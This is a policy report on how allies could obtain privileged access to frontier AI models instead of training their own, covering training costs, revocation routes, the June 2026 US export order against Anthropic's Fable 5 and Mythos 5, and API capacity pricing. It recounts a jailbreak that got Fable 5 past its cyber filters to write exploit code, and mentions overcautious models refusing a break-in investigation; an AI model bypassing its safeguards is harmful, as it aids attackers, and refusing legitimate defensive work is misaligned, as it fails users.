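# Forms of privileged allied access to frontier AI, from API priority to custody of weights

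## What a state gives up by not training frontier AI

Under privileged allied access to frontier AI, a state refrains from training frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In return, it gets better access than an ordinary customer to the frontier models built by companies in an allied supplier state. Today the supplier would in practice be the United States. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier AI, and that all fifty of the top-ranked models come from those two countries.

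To judge an offer of privileged access, an ally needs to know what it would have gained from having its own frontier model and what trying to train one would have cost.

### How a model is trained, stored and used

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every token that might come next. A token is roughly a short word or part of one. The function contains billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training is the search for good values for them. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are random too. Software running on thousands of specialized chips feeds the model text from an enormous collection, compares each prediction with the token that followed, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the right token more likely. The usual measure of progress is the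 loss, which falls as the predictions improve. It is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token.

Jared Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining is followed by reinforcement learning, in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models.

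A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token. A model that uses 450 billion weights for each token and trains on 27 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × (4.5 × 10¹¹) × (2.7 × 10¹³), or about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. Regulators have often set thresholds at 10²⁶ operations.

Training produces a file of weights. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single commercial hard drive, and anyone may download them. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model to get answers, which is called inference. Each token costs far less to produce than to train on, but inference costs continue for as long as people use the model.

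Most customers use a model through an API, which sends their requests over the internet to a model running on someone else's computers and returns its output. The developer keeps the weights and can log a request, refuse it, slow it down, substitute a different model or close the account.

### The seven benefits of training

A state whose own companies train frontier models gains capability, quantity of use, confidentiality, freedom to adapt the model, security of supply, technical knowledge, and income and bargaining power. The government can enjoy most of these without owning the developer, largely because it has legal authority over the company.

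Capability here means use of the best model as soon as it exists. Developers keep models to themselves for months. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic's charts of December 2026 include three internal models, from August, September and November, that no outside customer can buy. The November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released. The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, expects economic and military competition to be so close that the side with a slightly weaker model could lose. Woodward and Rogoyski answer in part that much defensive cyber work, such as sorting logs and deciding which patches to install first, does not need a frontier model.

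How much AI a state can use matters because computing power is scarce. The research group Epoch AI, in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), summarized a model of how many tokens the world can serve: supply grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand appears to grow about tenfold. In a shortage, the supplier decides who waits. Leicht notes that nobody can stockpile AI capability, and that an exporter might move its chips to its own training runs or domestic users. A state with its own model avoids this risk only if it also has the chips to run it.

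A third benefit is confidentiality. The questions an intelligence service asks a model reveal what the service is working on, and with ordinary API access they reach a foreign company's computers in readable form. Woodward and Rogoyski connect this to an older argument by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman that a state at the hub of a network can watch the traffic as well as stop it.

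Whoever holds a model's weights can adapt it, for example by training it further on secret documents or a neglected language, or by removing refusals that get in the way of military work. Of the seven things a state gives up, this freedom is probably the cheapest to obtain by other means. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that adapting an open-weight model to a national language or priority field costs single-digit millions of dollars.

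Security of supply means that no foreign government can switch the model off. The US government in effect did so in June 2026, when a licensing order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide. Training a model at home gives only partial protection, because the chips still come from abroad, and even the United States depends on Taiwanese factories to make them.

The technical knowledge that builds up inside a frontier laboratory is hard to buy. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models and developers, gained unusual access to Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because rival developers could use the confidential details to move faster.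 An ally that only uses models should expect to learn less than METR did.

Finally, the state gives up income and bargaining power. According to Josh You and Lynette Bye's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026), OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and then more than tripled in a single quarter. High revenue may not mean high profit, and Leicht regards model-building as a low-margin business in which the winner takes nearly everything. The bargaining power is less doubtful, because a state that hosts a developer can ask for concessions in return for access. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China.

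### What it costs to try

According to Epoch AI's cost modeling, which Woodward and Rogoyski cite, the cost of chips and energy for a frontier model's final training run has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016, and 3.5 a year since 2020. If this trend continues, the largest runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Chips and related hardware make up half to two-thirds of development cost, and research staff a quarter to a half.

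For the price of a whole effort Woodward and Rogoyski lean partly on consultancies. Company accounts are a firmer guide. Epoch AI assembled these for Anthropic and for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, in millions of dollars:

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, Jan–Sept 2025 | Z.ai, Jan–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for research and training | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Computing for inference | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
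| Staff and everything else | 2,900 | 134 | 120 |
| Total spending | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |

The Chinese figures come from the two companies' share-listing documents. Those for Anthropic rest on press reports of the company's projections in December 2025, and Epoch AI calls its own estimates somewhat speculative. The Anthropic figures are also out of date. Josh You (2026) found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that by the third quarter of 2026 the company was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing and infrastructure, against $433 million in all of 2023. Much of that presumably goes to serving customers rather than training, but a state that wanted its whole economy to run on its own model would face that expense too.

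In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimate that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together have less computing power than one cluster that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana. They also write that OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips by December 2025, with more than 200 megawatts of computing capacity. Woodward and Rogoyski count about 550,000 chips in Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The European Union's planned "gigafactories" would have about 100,000 each.

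Britain's public machines are much smaller still. Isambard-AI in Bristol, the country's most powerful public supercomputer when it opened in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, about one for every hundred at Colossus 2, whose chips are newer and faster. The government could rent private capacity or build more, but building is slow. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large AI data center takes about 34 months to go from project approval to running chips in Britain, compared with 24 in the United States.

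### Training compute and the claim that allies cannot compete

Leicht makes the usual case against trying to train frontier AI. Frontier development needs capital, energy, chips, talent and steady revenue to pay for the next round, and every country except the United States and China is behind on all of them. The most ambitious projects elsewhere are meant to reach the capacity that the United States had a year earlier.

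On December 4, 2026, Anthropic published a figure that weakens part of this case. Kaplan said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance marks, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, Radar Digital reported in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate how much computing Claude needs, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish also clarified that the total includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

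A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take roughly 70 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip of the previous generation. This assumes that each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and that the run achieves 40 percent of that. The run would take about a month on 100,000 H100s, or about a year and a half on Isambard-AI, which has chips of the same class, if it had no other users. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $170 million, which many governments could pay.

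So rich allies can afford a single training run, at least for most of the models Anthropic released in 2026. But Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶. By the arithmetic above, the final run would also have taken only about 4 percent of what Anthropic spent on research and training compute in 2025. The rest presumably went on experiments, other models and failures, and a newcomer would have to pay for its own failures too.

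The more serious obstacle is that Anthropic does not share the methods that let it use so little computing power. McCandlish credits algorithms with much of the recent progress, and Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. An ally with the same chips and ordinary methods would get a weaker model. Kaplan's figures for older models show how much can depend on the training after pretraining alone. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index.

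Methods do spread, though, and they cut the cost of reaching any given level of performance. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that algorithmic progress halves the computing needed for a given result about every eight months. Z.ai's spending in the first half of 2025, doubled to approximate a full year, was about a fifteenth of Anthropic's full-year spending. By October 2026 Z.ai had produced GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, which Epoch AI's *Data Insights* places six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Z.ai has surely spent more since, and it draws on a deep pool of Chinese engineers that Britain or Canada would struggle to match. Even so, a wealthy ally prepared to spend a few billion dollars could plausibly train a useful model some distance behind the leaders, though keeping level with them still looks out of reach.

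### The exchange of access for restraint

The value of an ally's restraint depends on whether the ally could build a competitive model. If allies had no chance of doing so, they would give up nothing by promising not to try, and Washington would have little reason to offer them anything in return.

Proposals to trade benefits for restraint borrow from nuclear policy, in which states that renounced weapons gained help with civilian reactors. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would let states import advanced chips only if they regulate frontier training and an international agency certifies that they do. He also proposes a US-led project in which allies would carry out frontier training runs together. In the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace*, a coalition of states would likewise accept safety rules and limits on proliferation in return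 for shared benefits. Neither plan quite matches the bargain described at the start. Belfield mainly offers chips, which an ally could use for training, whereas privileged access lets the ally use a finished model. Leicht urges middle powers to import frontier AI under government-backed agreements, but does not ask them to promise anything about training.

If an ally promises not to train frontier models in return for access, the supplier state has fewer frontier developers to watch, fewer places where spies could steal weights, and less pressure to race. The ally saves billions and gets a better model than it could have made. But the supplier can close an API in an afternoon, and an ally that has disbanded its research teams and canceled its data centers would need years to recover. Some writers would prefer that allies pool their money and build their own model.

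Anthropic's disclosure also makes restraint harder to define. Belfield treats 10²⁶ operations as the mark of a frontier training run and concedes that significant algorithmic improvements would make his plans "much less motivating." With good enough methods, an ally could now train a model as strong as most of the 2026 Claudes while keeping a promise to stay below 10²⁶. Since June, Anthropic has recommended that regulators lower the threshold to 10²⁵.

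No ally is publicly known to have signed such a bargain. The Emirati deal comes closest because it ties American technology to political conditions. But those conditions concern exports and China, and the Emirates have their own model family, Falcon. Leicht says the Tech Prosperity Deal between Britain and the United States is perhaps the closest to the import agreements he wants, but that it has stalled.

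If a supplier did make an offer, it could take any of six forms, or several at once:

1. Guaranteed API capacity sets aside computing power on the supplier's machines for the ally's requests.
2. Early access lets the ally's government testers examine a model before the public can use it.
3. Fine-tuning rights allow the ally to train a supplier's model further on data of its own choosing.
4. Classified and defense-tuned versions are models that a developer adapts for secret networks and military or intelligence work.
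5. On-premises deployment puts a supplier's model on computers in the ally's own buildings.
6. Custody of the weights gives the ally a copy of the file itself, whether readable, encrypted or in the hands of a third party.

Which of the seven things that training would have provided does each form of access replace? And how easily can the developer or the supplier state withdraw that access, leaving the ally with whatever model it can still run?

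## How access can be cut off

An ally can lose access to a model in four ways. The supplier state can order the developer to stop providing it. The developer can end or reduce the service under its contract. A technical control can keep the model from running, for example when the ally stops receiving a decryption key. The developer can also stop sending updates and support, so the ally's model gradually becomes outdated. These often combine, as in the June 2026 shutdown, when a legal order led to a technical block.

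### Four routes of revocation

The supplier state can cut off an ally's access by sending the developer a legal order, which can take effect on delivery. The ally is not a party to the order and may learn of it from the news. The effect depends on where the model runs. An API customer keeps the answers it has already received and access to any model the order doesn't cover. An ally with a usable copy of the weights can keep running the model.

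When the developer decides to cut off access, the contract sets any notice period. The developer may have its own reasons. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes how Anthropic declined to give its latest model to British government testers. The developer may also be acting on a private request from its own government. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that some weeks before the June order, US officials asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecommunications company from Mythos, its model for finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic quickly did so. Other news accounts identify the company as SK Telecom of South Korea, which denies any link with China. The Commerce Department had not yet required a license for any Mythos model, so the customer had no government order to challenge, only a contract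 with a supplier that wanted to stay on good terms with the US government.

Technical blocks enforce most legal and contractual decisions to end access, but access can also be blocked by mistake or because nobody extended an expiry date. An API customer's software sends a secret credential with every request to prove who is asking, and requests fail once the developer cancels it. Software installed on the ally's own computers may instead check a license file and stop working after the expiry date in it, which the ally knows in advance. In another design, the weights are encrypted, and the ally's machines must get a decryption key from the developer each time they load the model. If the developer refuses to send the key, a model already in memory would typically keep running until the next restart, after which the ally would still have the encrypted file but could not use it.

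Ending updates and support is the slowest way to cut off access. The developer makes this decision, and software companies usually announce it months ahead. API customers lose the retired model. An ally with its own copy keeps a working model, but nobody repairs newly found flaws in the software around it, and newer models overtake it. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber work. If that gap holds, by the middle of 2027 a copy of today's best closed model will have little advantage in cyber work over a free download.

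### The shutdown of June 12

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted cyber defenders in a program called Project Glasswing. The public got Fable 5, which had filters meant to stop it from helping with cyberattacks.

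Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way around some of those filters. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

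Accounts differ on what happened Friday morning. An official told Axios that the government had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had received no earlier sign that officials considered Fable a national security threat. Both sides agree that a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then required Anthropic to obtain a license before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

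The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have satisfied it. Email addresses and payment cards do not show citizenship, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check it in real time. By about 10 p.m. Eastern time, the company had switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. It left its older models running, so a British customer who lost Fable 5 could switch to Claude Opus 4.8. But Anthropic supplied that model too, and the same kind of order could cover it.

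Many accounts say that Anthropic had 90 minutes' notice. In a House of Lords debate on June 16, transcribed in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one speaker said the notice was less than 90 minutes. Anthropic did not mention the figure in its own account that night, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It wrote that the letter had arrived at 5:21 p.m., and later that the order "took effect immediately."

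The 90 minutes seem to come from earlier in the day. An unnamed Anthropic source told Axios that the government telephoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, citing a threat that it did not describe. That deadline would have passed at about 2:30, almost three hours before the letter came. If the source is right, the 90 minutes applied only to the telephone demand, and the binding order gave no grace period. Hospitals, financial firms and government researchers in Britain lost Fable 5 without warning, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

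### Britain's request and the return of the models

Prime Minister Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend asking the White House to restore British access. A source close to President Trump told *The Telegraph* that there was "zero chance" of a British exemption. Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) relays an administration official's comment to the *New York Post* that the restrictions existed to protect American technology, so exempting another country would be "completely illogical." Both sources are anonymous, but their remarks match the outcome, as Britain got no exemption.

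Few allies had a stronger claim to access than Britain. A minister told the Lords that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had been one of only a handful of organizations with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, said the ban had direct implications for defense. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that the European Union also lost access to Mythos, within days of Anthropic offering it in early June after weeks of negotiation.

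Leaders discussed the shutdown at the G7 summit in Évian, France. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared it to the 2008 financial crisis and warned against letting critical infrastructure depend on a single provider. Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reported that the French president led talks on supplying the most advanced models through "trusted partners."

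Washington adopted something like that idea on June 26, but for American organizations. Lutnick dropped the license requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to organizations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Chatham House notes that all of the approved organizations were from the United States, so a British engineer working for one of them could use Mythos 5 again but a British ministry could not. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time," and Fable 5 stayed under the original restrictions.

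The annex makes the official's description, "completely illogical," hard to accept. Commerce could evidently make exceptions for organizations it trusted, and nothing in the mechanism prevented it from naming a few in Britain, so leaving allies out was a political choice.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back for users worldwide on July 1 with a new filter. Anthropic had trained the filter to block the technique in Amazon's report, which it does more than 99 percent of the time. It also catches more harmless coding and debugging requests than before, and these then go to the older Opus 4.8. An ally could lose part of a model's usefulness this way even if its contract remained in force.

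Access to Mythos 5 returned less evenly. Anthropic no longer needed a license to supply it abroad, but it wrote on June 30 that it was still coordinating with the government on access for the wider group of Glasswing partners, including the international ones. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, without an export order. One person familiar with the June 12 order had told Axios that "companies will not screw with the White House."

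### Whether the government was right to act

The government's case starts from Anthropic's own statement that Mythos-class models were too dangerous to release to the general public. Fable 5 was such a model with filters in front of it, so any hole in the filters was a safety concern. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that they "reluctantly" imposed the controls after he refused (Tom's Hardware, *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). An official told Axios that no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos, which would explain why the order named only Anthropic.

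Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the decision before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying it rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call." The need for speed also supports the government's position, because a working jailbreak can spread in hours and a public rule takes months to write.

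Most of the public technical evidence comes from Anthropic, and it suggests that the danger was small. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, for one of them, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit it. Anthropic gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration. If those tests are sound, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 on June 12 could have used a different model for this task that same evening. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it.

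Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own product, and the pressure led it to build, within three weeks, the fix that Sacks says it had refused to make. But a warning with a deadline of a few days might have achieved the same without cutting off every hospital and bank that used the model.

In a letter of August 3 (U.S. Senate, 2026), Kirsten Gillibrand and four other senators accepted that the security concerns may have been real but objected to the secrecy of the standards and the lack of notice. They also warned that the shutdown might lead foreign governments and companies to turn to Chinese models, but their evidence for this is thin. They cite a Chinese laboratory whose share price roughly doubled after the shutdown, which reflects investors' expectations and doesn't show that customers switched. They also cite a company that used a Chinese model to investigate a break-in because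 American models refused to help. That is a complaint about overcautious filters, and it would apply even if Washington had not ordered the shutdown.

Damage to trust among allies is more plausible, though harder to measure. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* compares the embargo to the handling of the Snowden leaks about American surveillance, because in both cases Washington treated allies as adversaries and gave them a reason to treat it the same way. In a British parliamentary debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Technology Sovereignty*, one member proposed defining sovereign technology as technology that a foreign power could not switch off.

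### Whether remote use of a model is an export

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a license for certain transactions. Such letters take effect without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has sent them fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular buyers in China. A letter covering every foreign national in the world was new.

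Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows Commerce to set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows it to require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia but not Britain. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that these models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for fearing foreign intelligence services, but it finds no precedent for using that fear to justify a license requirement for every foreigner.

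To apply these provisions to a person typing into a website, Commerce also had to assume that letting someone use an AI model counts as exporting it, and that the model is "technology" in the legal sense, meaning information needed to develop, produce or use some other item.

For users inside the United States, the second assumption depends on the deemed export rule. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. For example, a company that shows controlled chip designs to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco has legally exported them to Canada.

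But a Fable 5 user sends a question and gets an answer while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, so the user receives nothing comparable to the designs. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Companies have relied on those opinions for years, and Mayer Brown points out that the bureau still had them on its website in June. In January, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote use. The bill would have had little purpose if Commerce already had that power.

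Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how Commerce might answer. It might argue that using a model gradually releases the technology inside it, because a rival can send the model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the replies, a practice called distillation. The essay responds by comparing this to object code, the form in which programs reach customers, which computers can run but people can barely read. Skilled engineers can work backward from object code to something like the source code, yet the regulations leave object code out of the deemed-export rule. If laborious extraction does not make object code a release, it is hard to see why it should make an answer from Fable 5 one. The analogy is legally strong, but in practice distillation may be the bigger leak, and Anthropic has often complained that Chinese laboratories do it.

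Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government and calls its authority plausible. Rozenshtein thinks weights fit the law best, but a control on weights would not affect ordinary API users, who never receive them. Such a control would affect Anthropic's foreign researchers, perhaps including some needed to fix the jailbreak. An answer might also count as technology if it contains information necessary for a controlled cyberweapon, and sending it abroad might then be an export. This would justify blocking such answers. To justify blocking everything, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not hold the dangerous answers back, a point the two sides disputed.

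Commerce may also have skipped a required procedure. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in section 4817(b)(2)(B) before treating the models as an emerging technology (U.S. House of Representatives, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler told the House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that "is informed" letters did not require one.

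Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23 and asked the judge to vacate the order. It claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), but that claimed right had not delayed the cutoff. Legion dropped the case after access returned, as its lawyers confirmed in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The court therefore never ruled on whether remote access is an export, and Commerce remains free to send a similar letter about another model. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal."

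### China's draft and the reach of each approach

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or APIs. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for new open-source exports. The newsletter ChinaTalk reported in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) that exporters must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

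The draft matters to American allies too, because their fallback may well be a Chinese open-weight model. They could keep using the models they have already downloaded, but future ones might need Beijing's permission before release.

In the table, "yes" means that the government could require a license for that form of access under the given approach, whether or not it requires one today. The US government, for instance, abandoned a 2025 rule on exporting weights, so it would need a new rule or letter to control them. The entries are inferences from the legal positions above, since neither government has ruled on all six forms.

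| Form of access | US theory of June 2026 | Earlier US position on remote access | China's October 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed API capacity | Yes | No | No |
| Early access for government testers | Yes | Only if testers receive the weights | Only if the model runs overseas |
| Fine-tuning rights | Yes | Only if weights leave the United States | Only if the tuned model runs overseas |
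| Classified and defense-tuned versions | Yes | Only if installed abroad | Only if installed overseas |
| On-premises deployment | Yes | Yes | Yes, for restricted models |
| Custody of the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, for restricted models |

The form of access also affects when a government can intervene. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* lists the transactions in the June 12 letter: sending a model out of the United States, moving it from one foreign country to another, transferring it within a foreign country, and releasing it to a foreign person in the United States. Continuing to run a copy that arrived earlier does not appear to be any of these. Under the June theory, an API customer needs Washington's permission for each use, because each use is a new export. An ally with readable weights needs permission only at delivery and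 for each new version. If the weights are encrypted, it would probably also need permission for each new key. The supplier state therefore has good reason to hesitate much longer before approving a delivery of weights than before approving an API account.

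## Guaranteed API capacity and priority

Guaranteed API capacity is the quickest form of privileged access to arrange and the easiest to cancel. The developer transfers no weights, and the ally builds nothing. The ally's ministries send requests to the developer's machines as any customer does, but their contract, perhaps backed by an agreement between the two governments, entitles them to more than an ordinary customer gets.

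A guarantee of API access contains three promises. Admission covers which models the ally may use and how soon after release. Capacity is the number of tokens per second the developer will process for the ally. Priority determines whose requests the developer serves first when it cannot serve everyone.

The promises of access, allowance and priority can each fail while the others hold. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, British customers lost access to that model even though the machines behind it still worked. A ministry with access to the newest model may have such a small allowance that its staff use it up by noon. A ministry with a large allowance may still have to wait at busy times because other customers' requests go first.

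### How developers sell reserved capacity

An ordinary API customer pays for tokens after using them and shares the machines with everyone else. The developer caps the tokens the customer may use each minute, called a rate limit, but does not promise that enough capacity will be available to reach it. When too many requests arrive at once, the developer's software queues some and rejects others with an error code, and the customer's software has to resend the rejected ones.

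Customers who need more certainty can buy capacity in advance. As OpenAI described its Scale Tier in 2025, a customer bought an allowance of input and output tokens per minute on one version of one model for at least 30 days, and OpenAI committed to 99.9 percent uptime. Anthropic's Priority Tier worked similarly, with commitments of one to twelve months, but its 99.5 percent uptime was only a target. Anthropic handled usage above the purchased amount as ordinary traffic.

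Microsoft sells "provisioned throughput" for OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud. Its documentation has warned that having a quota does not guarantee that capacity exists. Customers learn whether it does when they try to set up the service, and Microsoft advises them to do so before buying a long reservation, which is a discount despite its name. An ally that signed for a quota could therefore find later that the machines were already taken.

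Customers can also buy priority for individual requests. OpenAI's priority processing charges more per token for faster service and requires no commitment, but OpenAI may process requests at the standard speed and price if a customer's traffic rises too quickly. If most large customers buy priority, they again compete with one another for capacity, and developers do not usually disclose how many customers have the same status. An ally would need a stronger contract term, such as a limit on how much capacity the developer may sell at the same priority level.

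The contract also has to name the model. A developer short of chips could deliver every promised token from a smaller and cheaper one.

### A guarantee for half a million officials

Suppose an ally wants AI for 500,000 officials, roughly the number in the British civil service, and each official uses 200,000 tokens (about 150,000 words) a working day, mostly text that the model reads rather than writes. Someone who asks a chatbot a few questions would use far less, while a programmer whose AI agent rereads a large body of code at every step would use more.

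Together the officials would use 100 billion tokens a day. The Pentagon's "agentic workflows" use less than 1% as much, 894 million tokens a day, according to a Pentagon official quoted by DefenseScoop.

At an illustrative flat price of $5 per million tokens, the bill would be $500,000 a day, or $125 million over 250 working days. Real prices distinguish between input, the text a model reads, and output, the text it writes. Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026. The cost then depends on how much of the total is output:

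| Pricing | Average price per million tokens | Cost per day | Cost over 250 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative flat price | $5 | $500,000 | $125 million |
| Opus 4.6, 10 percent output | $7 | $700,000 | $175 million |
| Opus 4.6, 25 percent output | $10 | $1,000,000 | $250 million |

Discounts for repeated text and for work that can wait would lower these figures, though a stronger model would probably raise them. At five times the Opus prices, the middle case would cost $875 million.

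Peak demand is harder to meet than the daily total. Demand of 100 billion tokens a day averages about 1.2 million a second over 24 hours. If the officials do all their work within the same eight hours, the average over those hours triples to about 3.5 million a second, and the peak is higher still if they all start work at the same time.

Running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per weight per token. A model that uses 450 billion weights per token would therefore need about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at the peak. If each H100 chip achieves 30 percent of its rated 10¹⁵ operations a second, the developer would need roughly 10,000 of them, almost twice the number of chips in Isambard-AI. The true figure could be much higher, because chips are less efficient at writing text than at reading it, or much lower, because developers reuse stored results for text they have already processed.

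Renting 10,000 H100s all year at $2.50 an hour each would cost about $220 million, although the officials would use them for only 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours. A developer that could otherwise sell the idle hours would charge more, because the same machines running at the peak rate all year would produce about $770 million worth of tokens at the $7 average price. The price of a guarantee therefore depends heavily on whether the developer may sell the idle hours to customers who accept that the ally's requests come first.

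A developer could serve British ministries partly with machines that its American customers leave idle overnight, because the British working day ends at about the time offices in California open and overlaps with New York's by only three hours. This advantage will shrink as agents that run around the clock do more of the work.

Compensation for failure is small. Amazon has applied a scale common in cloud contracts to Bedrock, its service for renting models. The customer gets a credit against later bills worth 10 percent of the month's charges if uptime falls below 99.9 percent, 25 percent if it falls below 99 percent, and 100 percent if it falls below 95 percent. The customer usually has no other claim.

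In the $175 million case, the monthly bill is about $14.6 million. An outage lasting one eight-hour working day would reduce uptime for a 30-day month to 98.9 percent. The credit would be about $3.6 million, or $7 for each official who lost a day's use. Cloud contracts also tend to excuse failures caused by government orders, so a cutoff like the one in June might earn no credit. A government negotiating for half a million users could ask for better terms, but a larger credit would not replace the lost capacity.

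### The shortage of 2026

Reserved capacity matters most when computing is scarce, as it was in 2026. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips*, published that May by CNAS, a Washington think tank, argues that chip production had replaced electricity as the main limit on AI computing. Anthropic had tightened customers' limits at peak hours, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called his company "supply constrained."

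Executives have reasons to talk up demand for their products, so the rental market is better evidence of demand. Computing power normally gets cheaper as newer chips arrive, but the rental price of the H100, which Nvidia brought to market in 2023, was higher in spring 2026 than it was several years earlier.

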